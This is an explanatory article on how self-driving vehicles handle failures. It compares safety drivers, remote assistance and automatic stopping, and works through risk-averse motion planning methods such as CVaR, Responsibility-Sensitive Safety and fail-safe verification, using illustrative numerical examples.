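# Human safety drivers or automatic stopping: how self-driving vehicles should handle their own failures

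## What happens when a self-driving vehicle cannot continue

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software, which engineers call the automated driving system, can do all the driving for at least part of a trip while nobody steers or watches the road. Every such system will eventually be unable to continue, because a sensor breaks, a road floods, or the software cannot handle a situation. A fallback must then take over the driving or end the trip safely. The fallback can be a person in the car or in a distant office, automatic behavior such as slowing, stopping and pulling over, or a mix of the two. The developer's choice affects who is safe, both inside the car and around it, and what kind of ride the passenger gets.

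When a self-driving car reaches a traffic light that has lost power, its software may be unable to decide whether to go. If an employee is behind the wheel, they take over and drive across the junction. If nobody on board can drive, the car may stop at the line and ask an off-site worker, who looks through the car's cameras before answering. Or it may pull over, switch on its hazard lights and end the trip. Both driverless responses occurred during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis sent staff a spike of requests for confirmation at dark signals and later pulled over on the company's instruction.

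If a safety driver is paying attention and takes over, the passenger loses a few seconds. If the car waits for an answer from a remote operator, the passenger and the traffic behind are delayed until the answer arrives. If the car pulls over, it clears the junction but leaves the passenger short of the destination.

### The driving task and its limits

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. It divides the driving task into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. Choosing the destination and departure time is not part of the task, so a dispatcher who sends a car across town does not count as its driver.

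Every system except the most general kind also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A brief lapse in conditions does not always count as leaving the domain. For example, a highway system that needs visible lane lines may rely on its map and the car ahead where the paint fades for a short stretch, and call for a human only if the lines stay hidden.

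SAE International calls for fallback when either a failure stops the system from driving reliably or the vehicle leaves the system's operational design domain. A human who performs the fallback may keep driving if the vehicle still works, and so finish the passenger's trip. Under SAE International's definition, an automated driving system that performs its own fallback stops the vehicle, which interrupts or ends the trip.

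The dark traffic light fits neither trigger very well. Waymo designed its software to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, which suggests that a single dead signal is inside the domain. Nothing in the car has broken either, but the car can still hesitate. Much of what goes wrong with driverless vehicles in traffic may be of this kind, and remote help exists for such cases.

### Who must act at Levels 2, 3 and 4

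SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for fallback, and they differ most clearly in who has to act when the system fails.

At Level 2, the driver has to take over when the system cannot continue, and may get no warning. The system steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognize or respond to some events on the road, so the driver has to watch both the road and the system and step in without being prompted. SAE International uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5.

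At Level 3, the system does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for, and the person in the driver's seat need not supervise it. When the system fails or nears the limits of those conditions, it issues a takeover request (SAE International calls it a "request to intervene"), and the person must resume driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. The person must also respond to obvious mechanical problems that trigger no alert, such as a blown tire that pulls the car to one side. SAE International calls this readiness to respond "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to hearing a fire alarm, which doesn't require watching the alarm.

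At Level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself and stop the vehicle without relying on a person. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep when the freeway ends. Level 5 works the same way but is not limited to certain roads or conditions.

The 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions*, published in September, expresses the contrast in shorter labels, which SAE warns are not the definitions. The label for Level 3 is now automated driving with human driving needed "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and the label for Level 4 is automated driving with human driving "not needed to mitigate risk".

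A vehicle's automation level describes what the manufacturer intends, though people often read it as a grade the vehicle has earned. A robotaxi designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even if an employee at the wheel has to intervene. A Level 3 owner who has dozed off is still formally the person who will take over. The level therefore identifies which person or system should act, but not how reliably they do so.

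### The people who stand behind the software

Five human roles come up often, differing in where the person sits, what they can control and how much time they have.

| Role | Where | What the person can do | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver (trained employee) | Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate at any moment | Immediate; may get no alert |
| Safety monitor (employee) | On board, often in the passenger seat | Stop the vehicle; may lack full driving controls | Immediate; may get no alert |
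| Fallback-ready user (ordinary customer) | Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate | At least several seconds after a takeover request |
| Remote assistant (employee or contractor) | Off site | Answer questions or suggest a path | Varies; the car may already be standing still |
| Remote driver | Off site | Steer, brake and accelerate over a data link | Immediate |

"Safety driver" and "safety monitor" are industry terms. The 2021 edition of J3016 has no entry for either and uses only the term "test driver". A safety driver has the same seat and pedals as a fallback-ready user, but an employer pays the safety driver to watch the road, whereas a customer buys a Level 3 feature largely to avoid having to watch it. When a safety driver takes over because of a failure or a safety concern, companies record a disengagement, which is a switch from automated to manual driving.

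A safety monitor without a steering wheel can stop the car when its software makes an error, but can do little else. If the car has already stopped at a traffic light that has lost power, the monitor can't get it moving again.

News reports often confuse remote assistance with remote driving. In remote assistance, the automated driving system keeps driving and the human supplies information. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed. In remote driving, the human steers and brakes, and has the authority to overrule the system. The difference also affects the level of automation, because SAE International classes a feature as Level 3 if the vehicle relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback,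 whether or not a driver is on board.

The industry is still working out what remote assistants need to know. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a voluntary baseline for training, qualifying and assessing them, with guidance on screen design and the assistants' well-being (AVSC, 2026).

### What counts as a safe enough stop

When a trip cannot or should not go on, the aim is to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives a similar definition but includes the risk of "a collision or other loss". BSI also calls the driving that leads up to the stop the minimal risk maneuver, while the 2021 edition of SAE's J3016 has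 no name for it. For example, a vehicle may perform the maneuver by pulling onto the shoulder and reach the condition once it is stopped there with its hazard lights on.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe a stopped vehicle is, because other drivers can still hit a car parked on the edge of a fast road. BSI's first version, in January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June of that year BSI had changed this to a condition that reduces the risk, and it has kept to that since.

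Where the vehicle should stop depends on what has failed and where it is. In one BSI example, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder (the emergency lane), slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. In another, a low-speed shuttle in a town might halt at once if its forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, is damaged. Presumably, the highway car can still sense enough to change lanes, and stopping in a fast lane would be a serious hazard. The shuttle has lost much of its forward view, people may be walking in front of it, and a sudden halt at its speed endangers few. An earlier industry draft, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), also based the right behavior on the surroundings and the state of the vehicle.

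This flexibility has a drawback, which Bryant Walker Smith describes in an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He asks whether a car that has stopped in an active travel lane can be in a minimal risk condition. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, the car physically cannot reach the shoulder, so the best any driver could do is stop in the lane, turn on the flashers and call for help. The same holds if a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road. Now suppose the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The wheels, brakes and road are all fine, and there is an empty shoulder a few feet away, but the car stops in the lane because the system can no longer tell whether the path to the shoulder is clear.

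The SAE definition lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the failure, so all three stops may qualify. Smith would split the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in the automated driving system. The *expected* condition also accounts for the rest of the vehicle and the road, but assumes that the automated driving system itself has no faults. After the deer strike, the attainable condition is a stop in the travel lane and the expected one is a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed, even if it did the best it could given its faults.

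Smith argues that without such a minimum standard, the definition of Level 4 is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, then any system that reliably stops somewhere achieves it and would qualify as Level 4. Yet a car that merely stops in its lane when the human does not respond has long been the standard example of Level 3.

SAE International partly addresses this with a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a controlled stop in the vehicle's current path. It applies when a Level 3 user ignores the takeover request for too long, or when a catastrophe such as the loss of both main and backup power has completely disabled the automated driving system. The deer-strike car falls between these cases because its system is damaged but still running. Smith's proposal covers it, but he concedes that somebody must then decide which parts of a car belong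 to the automated driving system, and that the answer is not obvious for a part such as a brake actuator. Even so, his distinction is more useful for judging a fleet. A company that counts every stop as achieving a minimal risk condition will have an excellent record even if some of its cars are left standing in traffic. The worst of these outcomes is immobilization, in which a vehicle stops in an active lane and stays there until a person comes to retrieve or drive it.

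### Two kinds of caution

Calling a self-driving car "risk-averse" can refer to how it drives when everything works. A risk-averse planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, gives rare, severe outcomes more weight than their expected harm would justify. Such a car tends to leave larger gaps, brake sooner and wait for a longer opening before it turns.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program the vehicles to stop when they are unsure. This fallback rule does not determine how boldly a car drives the rest of the time. A developer could build a car that merges assertively but stops at the first sensor fault, or one that always drives slowly but can return to its depot with a damaged sensor. Passengers would notice the slow driving on every trip, but they might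 never experience a fallback stop, or might experience only one, at a bad moment.

At a dark traffic light, a car that is only being cautious can look like one that has failed. If pedestrians keep crossing and the planner accepts only a gap with almost no chance of a collision, the car may never find one and stay stopped. A rider quoted in The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up* suspected something like this before he got out and walked, though he was guessing.

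### Order and proportion

Nearly all self-driving systems use both human help and automatic stopping. A Level 3 car first asks its owner to take over and may stop in its lane if the owner does not respond. A Level 4 car with a driver's seat may invite the person in it to drive when the freeway ends, and parks itself if that person is asleep. When traffic lights are out, Waymo's robotaxis try to treat the junction as a four-way stop, sometimes check with a remote worker, and can pull over.

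A passenger cannot always take control from a Level 4 system. SAE International allows the system to block a passenger's attempt to perform the fallback, because this may reduce the risk of a crash. It also allows the system to delay a handover the passenger has requested, for instance until the car is out of a tight curve.

Within legal limits, developers choose who or what acts first, how long the car waits before trying the next option, and how often to use each one. They also revise these choices over time. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about outages so that they would cross dead signals more decisively, which moves some of the work from the remote staff back to the software.

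## How extreme caution is programmed into a motion planner

A motion planner compares many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. Developers make it cautious by changing how it compares paths or by forbidding some of them.

### From many candidate paths to one

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that shows the usual steps clearly. The software first generates a set of candidate trajectories, each specifying where the car will be and how fast it will be moving at each moment. One candidate might hold the lane and speed, another might brake gently, and another might swing out to pass a cyclist.

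Next, a neural network predicts where the other road users will go. For each one, it gives the most likely path and a spread of probability around that path, since the cyclist may keep straight or drift left. The planner compares the car's planned positions with these spreads to calculate a collision probability for each candidate at each moment.

The planner then scores the candidates. It multiplies the collision probability by an estimate of the injury a crash would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this estimate to US crash records. It depends on the masses and speeds of the two parties and on the angle and area of impact, with separate curves for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The risk then goes into a sum:

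total cost = risk + discomfort + lost progress

Sharp acceleration and jerky movement raise the discomfort term, and slow driving raises the progress term. For one time step, the car follows the candidate with the lowest total, and then the planner repeats the process with fresh sensor data. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, give the rate of fast replanning as 20 cycles a second or more.

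Because of this repetition, a car seldom follows a trajectory to its end. It can start braking for a pedestrian and drop the plan a fraction of a second later, when the pedestrian stops at the curb. But if waiting scores best in one cycle and nothing changes, it scores best in the next cycle too.

### Three ways to count a rare crash

In an invented example, a parked van blocks the lane, and the car has to cross the center line to get around it. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 for lost time. Passing carries no penalty with probability 99.9%, but with probability 0.1% an oncoming car appears too late to avoid, and the crash carries a penalty of 500. The expected penalty for passing is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so a planner that minimizes the expected penalty passes.

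The simplest way to make this planner more cautious is to put a weight, w, on expected harm:

cost of a path = lost progress + discomfort + w × (probability of a crash × harm)

The car passes when w = 1. When w is above 2, passing scores worse than waiting, so the car stays behind the van. But the weight scales all expected harm alike, so a likely scrape and an unlikely death still count the same if probability times harm is equal.

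A developer can also cap the probability of a collision, which engineers call a chance constraint:

choose the cheapest path for which P(collision) ≤ δ

The car may pass the van if δ is 1%, but if δ is 0.01% it must wait for as long as the van stays. This rule doesn't account for how severe a crash would be, so Geisslinger and colleagues cap risk, which is probability times harm. Their planner will not overtake a group of cyclists if doing so would exceed the cap and it can stay behind them. When every candidate path exceeds the cap, the planner stops scoring comfort and progress and picks the path with the least risk.

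The measure most closely tied to rare disasters is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean cost in the worst share of outcomes. If C is the uncertain cost, E is the average and α is the share, then

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }

For the van, let α be 1%. The worst 1% of outcomes consists of the 0.1% that end in a crash and another 0.9% that end harmlessly. Their mean cost is (0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 0) / 1 = 50. Waiting has a cost of 1, so a planner that ranks paths by this mean waits.

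*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives this formula along with a more familiar one, the average of all costs at or above the threshold where the worst share begins, which is called the value at risk. The familiar formula gives the wrong answer for the van. More than 99% of passes end harmlessly, so the threshold is 0. Every outcome costs at least 0, so the average includes every outcome and comes to 0.5 again. A planner that used only value at risk would not account for the crash at all.

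The choice of α sets how cautious the car is:

| Outcomes averaged | Mean cost of passing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.5 | Pass |
| Worst 50% | 1 | Tie |
| Worst 10% | 5 | Wait |
| Worst 1% | 50 | Wait |
| Worst 0.1% | 500 | Wait |

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) proves the general rule for risks with two outcomes. If the bad outcome's probability p is smaller than the share of worst outcomes being averaged, its weight in the average is p divided by that share. Averaging over the worst 1% therefore gives a crash with a probability below 1% a weight 100 times its probability.

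CVaR can also replace a chance constraint. CVaR is the mean of the worst share of outcomes, which is never lower than the threshold where that share begins, so limiting CVaR also limits the threshold. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) uses CVaR this way in a planner that samples several futures and penalizes the worst shortfalls in safe distance. To save computing time, the planner checks only ten moments along the path.

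All of this depends on estimating very small probabilities accurately. A planner that averages the worst 1% of outcomes will wait behind the van whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 50,000, while one that averages all outcomes will wait only above 1 in 500. A handful of sampled futures is too few to estimate a 1-in-50,000 chance. One remedy is to check the predictions against what happened. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) computes the clearance a path should leave, either for one predicted future or for the worst share of many, and calibrates the result against observed outcomes. That helps with ordinary errors, but a record that contains no crash of a certain kind provides little evidence of how often it occurs.

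*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) proposes axioms that any rational measure of risk should satisfy and warns of pitfalls in the common measures. A natural requirement is that a path should not rank below another if it turns out at least as well in every possible future. A penalty on variability can break this rule because unusually good outcomes also increase variability.

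### Whose risk the planner counts

A car can be extremely cautious about risk to its passenger and much less cautious about risk to a cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some built to be dangerous. One planner ignored risk, one minimized only the risk to its own car, and one spread risk across everybody by combining several ethical principles. These included minimizing total risk, sharing risk equally, and giving extra weight to the greatest possible harm to any one person.

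Both planners that accounted for risk lowered it for all groups. The fair planner kept the car's occupants about as safe as the selfish one did and cut the risk to pedestrians and cyclists much further. In the simulated crashes, however, road users outside the car suffered about as much harm under the fair planner as under the selfish one. This result is less clear because there were few crashes to count. The other traffic followed fixed courses whatever the car did, so the experiment could not show what happens when a cautious car surprises the driver behind.

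Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights as a demonstration and left the actual weights and the cap on risk to public debate. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents planning software that can switch between minimizing the risk to the car and minimizing the risk to other road users.

### A following distance with the worst case built in

A developer can assume a limit on how badly other drivers will behave and plan for that limit, instead of estimating how likely they are to do something dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-systems company Mobileye, take this approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They do so partly because test mileage cannot prove a planner safe. They calculate that a company would need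 to drive about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one death per billion hours, and any change to the planning code would restart the count.

They also argue that no planner can promise to avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other vehicles on all sides, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. A car could avoid that position only by never leaving the parking lot. So the rules are meant only to ensure that the car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

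The basic rule is not to hit the car in front. Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, may still accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car may brake at up to B. The minimum safe distance is

d = max{ 0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B) }

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming the worst case, in which it is still speeding up. The next term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because the front car also moves forward as it stops.

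Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², the distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 m. With a response time of 1 s and braking of 3 m/s², it is 15 + 1 + 48.2 − 14.1 = 50.1 m. The slower response alone would raise the distance from 25.7 m to 38.1 m, and the gentler braking alone would raise it to 36.4 m. At this speed, the shorter distance is a gap of 1.7 seconds and the longer one is a gap of 3.3 seconds. Other drivers will often merge into the longer gap.

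If the gap becomes too short, the car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the distance rules in formal models for cars traveling in the same direction and for oncoming cars.

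If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed B of 8 m/s², the required gap in the first case grows to 28.5 m, so a car following at 25.7 m could hit it. A developer can guard against this by assuming a larger B. In the extreme case, the developer assumes the front car can stop instantly, which removes the subtracted term and increases the gap to 39.8 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values.

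### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Fail-safe planning extends the idea of a bounded worst case to the whole path. An early version, in Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, plans around what other drivers will most probably do, but always keeps an emergency maneuver ready that can stop the car without a collision. Pek and Althoff's method works as a layer on top of any planner, including a learned one.

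In each cycle, the ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path. A prediction program calculates everywhere that other road users could legally reach at each moment, and these regions grow as it predicts further ahead. The software finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all of these regions. From there it computes an emergency path, in which the car brakes if that is enough and otherwise swerves into the next lane or onto the shoulder. The emergency path must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.

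The car may drive the proposed path only if this calculation succeeds, and only as far as the escape point. If the calculation fails, the car follows the last plan that passed, including its emergency ending. The proof that the car always has a safe plan is by induction. The car starts from a standstill, which counts as safe, and in every later cycle it has either a new verified plan or the old one. If the danger passes during an emergency stop, the car can return to normal driving without finishing the stop.

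A car driven this way can still move briskly, because the software constrains only the escape maneuver. Pek and Althoff tried to make the software fail in 127 experiments with a BMW test car, which avoided a collision every time. In one, they put a foam car in its lane and connected a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car, and the safety layer stopped the BMW just short of it. In other runs, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked hard, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The swerve around the pedestrian reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², about half that of gravity.

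To see how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded human drivers on a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich and ran the check on the recordings afterward. On the trip with the most interventions, it failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64%. Based on the reported percentages, 47 of these interventions were justified and 54 were false alarms. The most common justified cause was that the human driver was following too closely. The most common false alarm occurred because the software did not account for right-of-way rules. For instance, it allowed for an oncoming car turning left across the BMW's path when that car had to give way.

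The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately have noticed, which seems optimistic. If the car was traveling at the average speed of the drives, about 12.3 m/s, slowing by 30% in that time means braking at roughly 2 m/s² for no visible reason.

Others have since built fail-safe paths into different designs, so that the planner has a stop ready before the fallback needs it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every driving behavior, such as following a lane, to supply both a normal path and an emergency path that the system can use after a failure. *SanDRA* (2025) lets a large language model make driving decisions and checks them against the regions that other traffic could reach, while a parallel program keeps a fail-safe path available.

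### What the guarantee assumes

Pek and Althoff's proof depends on the system detecting every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. If the system misses a pedestrian, the planner has no region around them to avoid, and a path straight through them can pass the check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat hardware faults and software bugs separately from the planner's decisions, though they give a method for limiting sensing errors. Verified planning therefore protects least against some of the failures that make a fallback necessary.

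A road user may also be hidden behind a truck, and a safety check can cover that case only by assuming that someone might emerge. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the method to such places and describes how making rare emergency stops gentler for passengers would slow their everyday trips. A gentle stop takes longer than a hard one, so the software has to predict further ahead. The regions that others might occupy become larger, more of the proposed paths fail the check, and the car drives more cautiously all the time. The paper uses emergency braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

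The remaining assumptions concern other people. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the goal "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. In the BMW experiments, the prediction program also limited pedestrians' predicted speed to 2 m/s, which is slower than a running child. Pek and Althoff criticize Responsibility-Sensitive Safety because it depends on other drivers following common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method depends on other drivers following the law, so the two approaches are closer than the criticism suggests. However, their prediction program can adjust to a particular road user who misbehaves.

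When Pek and Althoff's car stays in its lane, the software leaves out the traffic following it, because the law requires those drivers to keep their distance. The car can therefore make an emergency stop that passes every check and still be hit from behind. The driver behind would be to blame, but the passenger could still be hurt. The van example similarly gives waiting a fixed cost of 1 and no chance of a rear-end crash.

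### When no path is safe enough

Each of these methods can leave the car with no acceptable path. This is called the freezing robot problem, and the usual reference for it is *Unfreezing the Robot*, a 2010 paper by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause about robots that move through crowds. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause. The robot predicts a range of possible movements for each pedestrian, and these ranges widen the further ahead it predicts, until together they cover all the ground in front of it and every path appears blocked.

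The same paper reports an argument that a robot could freeze even if it predicted everyone's path perfectly. If a row of people walked toward it shoulder to shoulder along a corridor, and it treated their paths as fixed, it would find no gap to aim for. In reality, they would move apart for it, as they would for another person. The robot needs a model of joint collision avoidance, in which other people's movements depend partly on its own.

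A driver who joins dense traffic relies on someone else slowing down a little. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, and reject it because a car that cautious would block traffic. A robotaxi that waits at a dark junction for a perfect gap between pedestrians is in effect following the same rule.

Modeling how other drivers yield can remove much of the problem. In the van example, suppose the planner learns that oncoming drivers nearly always slow down when a car is already passing, so that the chance of a crash is 0.001% rather than 0.1%. The mean of the worst 1% falls from 50 to 0.5, and even the risk-averse planner pulls out. But the car now depends on other drivers to yield, and if the model overestimates how often they do, the planner will underestimate the risk of pulling out.

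Some freezing would remain in any case. *Frozone* (2020) computes the zone where a robot is likely to get stuck among pedestrians and steers the robot around it. The robot froze less often than with the collision-avoidance methods it was compared with, but according to the paper, no robot can avoid freezing entirely unless people cooperate. Geisslinger and colleagues mention that pedestrians may instead step out in front of a self-driving car because they know it will stop. Their planner can respond by giving somewhat less weight, though never zero, to the risk to a person who breaks the rules, but they left this feature out of the simulations.

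A developer can also relax the safety requirement when no action satisfies it. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that demanding zero risk at every step may leave the controller with no permissible action. Its framework allows a small amount of risk at each step, penalizes its use, and sets an upper limit. This keeps the car moving, but the developer must explicitly decide how much danger is tolerable.

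How far ahead the planner looks also matters. In the van example, it compares 1 unit of waiting with 50 units of tail risk in every cycle, so it keeps waiting and could stay behind an abandoned van all day. If it looked far enough ahead to see that the whole delay would add up to more than 50 units, it would pass. Majumdar and Pavone point out that measures of risk need additional properties when decisions come in sequence, and the van example is a simple illustration of why.

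### How risk-aware learned planners perform

Planners that learn from recorded driving now use the same measures. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, start from an existing planner called DrivoR, which turns camera images into 64 candidate paths and gives each a score. They leave the cameras, the network that processes the images and the candidates alone and replace only the scoring. For each candidate, the new software imagines four different ways the scene could develop and estimates the consequences of taking that path in each. It then ranks the candidates by

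score = mean − 0.5 × (mean − CVaR) − 0.1 × spread

A high score is good, CVaR is the mean of the worst 20% of outcomes, and the spread is the standard deviation across the four futures. This scoring is moderately cautious, because half the weight stays on the ordinary average and using the worst 20% multiplies the weight of a rare crash by only five. The software might also never represent a one-in-a-thousand event like the crash in the van example, because it imagines only four futures, unless training happened to steer one of them toward it.

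The results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, show a small cost in progress:

| Measure (higher is better) | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scenes: no at-fault collision | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Standard scenes: time to collision | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Standard scenes: progress | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Hard scenes, second stage: no at-fault collision | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Hard scenes, second stage: progress | 70.0 | 68.7 |

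On the standard scenes, the cautious planner still made more progress than the human drivers in the recordings, who scored 87.5. The comfort score stayed at a perfect 100. So on this test, this degree of risk aversion improves the collision figures with very little loss of performance.

Much of the improvement, however, came from predicting consequences better, which reduces a planner's need for caution. Zhao and colleagues added their components one at a time to a simplified version of DrivoR. On the hard scenes, the components that predict each candidate's consequences step by step raised the overall score by 1.7 points, and estimating a range of outcomes added another 1.4. Ranking by risk, the last component, added 0.7.

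The benchmark also favors caution in two ways. In the standard scenes, the other traffic replays its recorded movements and does not respond to the car. The collision measure counts only crashes that are the car's fault, so a needless stop that led to a rear-end collision would probably not affect it.

HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructed street scenes, is a harder test because the car's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. The overall driving score there rose from 35.7 to 39.5, and in the most extreme scenes from 32.5 to 39.2. The average share of the route completed hardly changed, at 50.1% compared with 49.8%. In the easy scenes it fell from 80.9% to 76.5%, so the added caution seems to have reduced progress most in the scenes with the least danger.

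## When to hand over, drive on or stop: models of the choice

A motion planner compares paths over the next few seconds. When a sensor fails or a storm approaches, the comparison has to cover a much longer period, because a car that stops may stay there until someone deals with it. The car can hand control to a person, stop, or keep driving with reduced capability, and these options can all be compared by their expected harm.

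### Putting the options on one scale

A handover goes wrong when the person responds too late or does the wrong thing. Its expected harm is

handover = probability that the person fails × harm of the resulting crash

Part of the risk of a stop comes from getting to the stopping place, for instance by changing lanes with a damaged sensor. The rest comes from standing there:

stop = risk of the maneuver + (hazard per minute × minutes stopped)

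Driving on only postpones the end of the trip, so its cost includes whatever comes afterward:

driving on = (risk per minute with reduced capability × minutes driven) + cost of the stop or handover that follows

In this example, which uses invented figures, the crash that follows a failed handover has a harm of 1, and the person fails to take over 3% of the time. The expected harm of handing over is therefore 0.03. If the car stops instead, it stands for 20 minutes.

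| Stopping place | Risk of the maneuver | Hazard per minute | Cost of a 20-minute stop | Length of stop that costs as much as the handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 280 minutes |
| Freeway shoulder | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | About 33 minutes |
| Live freeway lane | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.2 | About 2 minutes |

Stopping is much better on the side street and much worse in the live lane. On the shoulder, it is better only if help comes reasonably soon. If a tow truck takes 40 minutes, the loss from stopping rises to 0.036, and handing over would have been better.

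These figures compare one stop with one handover, but software that stops whenever it is unsure may stop far more often than a person would need to take over. It will stop for many things that a driver would glance at and pass. If it stops ten times for every handover that would have been needed, the total for stopping on the side street is 10 × 0.004 = 0.04, against 0.03 for the handover, so handing over becomes the better choice even in the best of the three places to stop. The break-even point is 7.5 stops per handover on the side street and 1.5 on the shoulder.

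A Level 3 car can ask its owner to drive, then stop in its lane if nobody responds. If every failed handover ended in that stop instead of a crash, the expected harm from asking first would be 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, well below the 0.02 for going straight to the shoulder. But the automatic stop only helps when the owner does nothing. If the owner grabs the wheel and swerves the wrong way, the software registers a takeover. The model therefore needs to split the 3% failure rate into owners who don't respond and owners who respond badly, which is one reason to run experiments on takeovers.

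The scale also leaves out harm that occurs without a crash. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that a car poses less risk when it moves less. They collected public reports of self-driving vehicles that blocked buses, streetcars and emergency crews, including an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin. Although these reports can't show how many stops went well, they do show that the hazard per minute should include the risk from obstruction, which on some streets could exceed the risk of a collision.

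### When the least bad stop is still unacceptable

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that even the least risky stop available may carry more risk than society accepts. In 2019, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium noted that SAE International's definition contained no acceptance criteria, and it asked standards bodies to settle when a car should give up trying to park and stop in its path.

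Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, discuss the stopped state as a means of keeping a car within its operational design domain. As Kröger and Brettin summarize their position, a minimal risk condition can count as acceptable only in light of three quantities: how often the car performs the maneuver, how risky the resulting position is, and how quickly someone resolves the stop. A simple way to combine them, leaving aside the maneuver itself, is

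risk per hour of driving = stops per hour × hazard per minute in that position × average minutes until resolved

With the invented figures for the shoulder, a car that stops once in 500 hours adds 1/500 × 0.0008 × 20 = 0.000032 per hour. Clearing the car in 10 minutes instead of 20 would halve this, as would halving the number of stops. Software engineers have the most influence over how often the car stops, the road limits where it can stop, and the operator's staffing largely determines how long it waits. A test of the vehicle alone therefore can't establish that its stops are acceptable.

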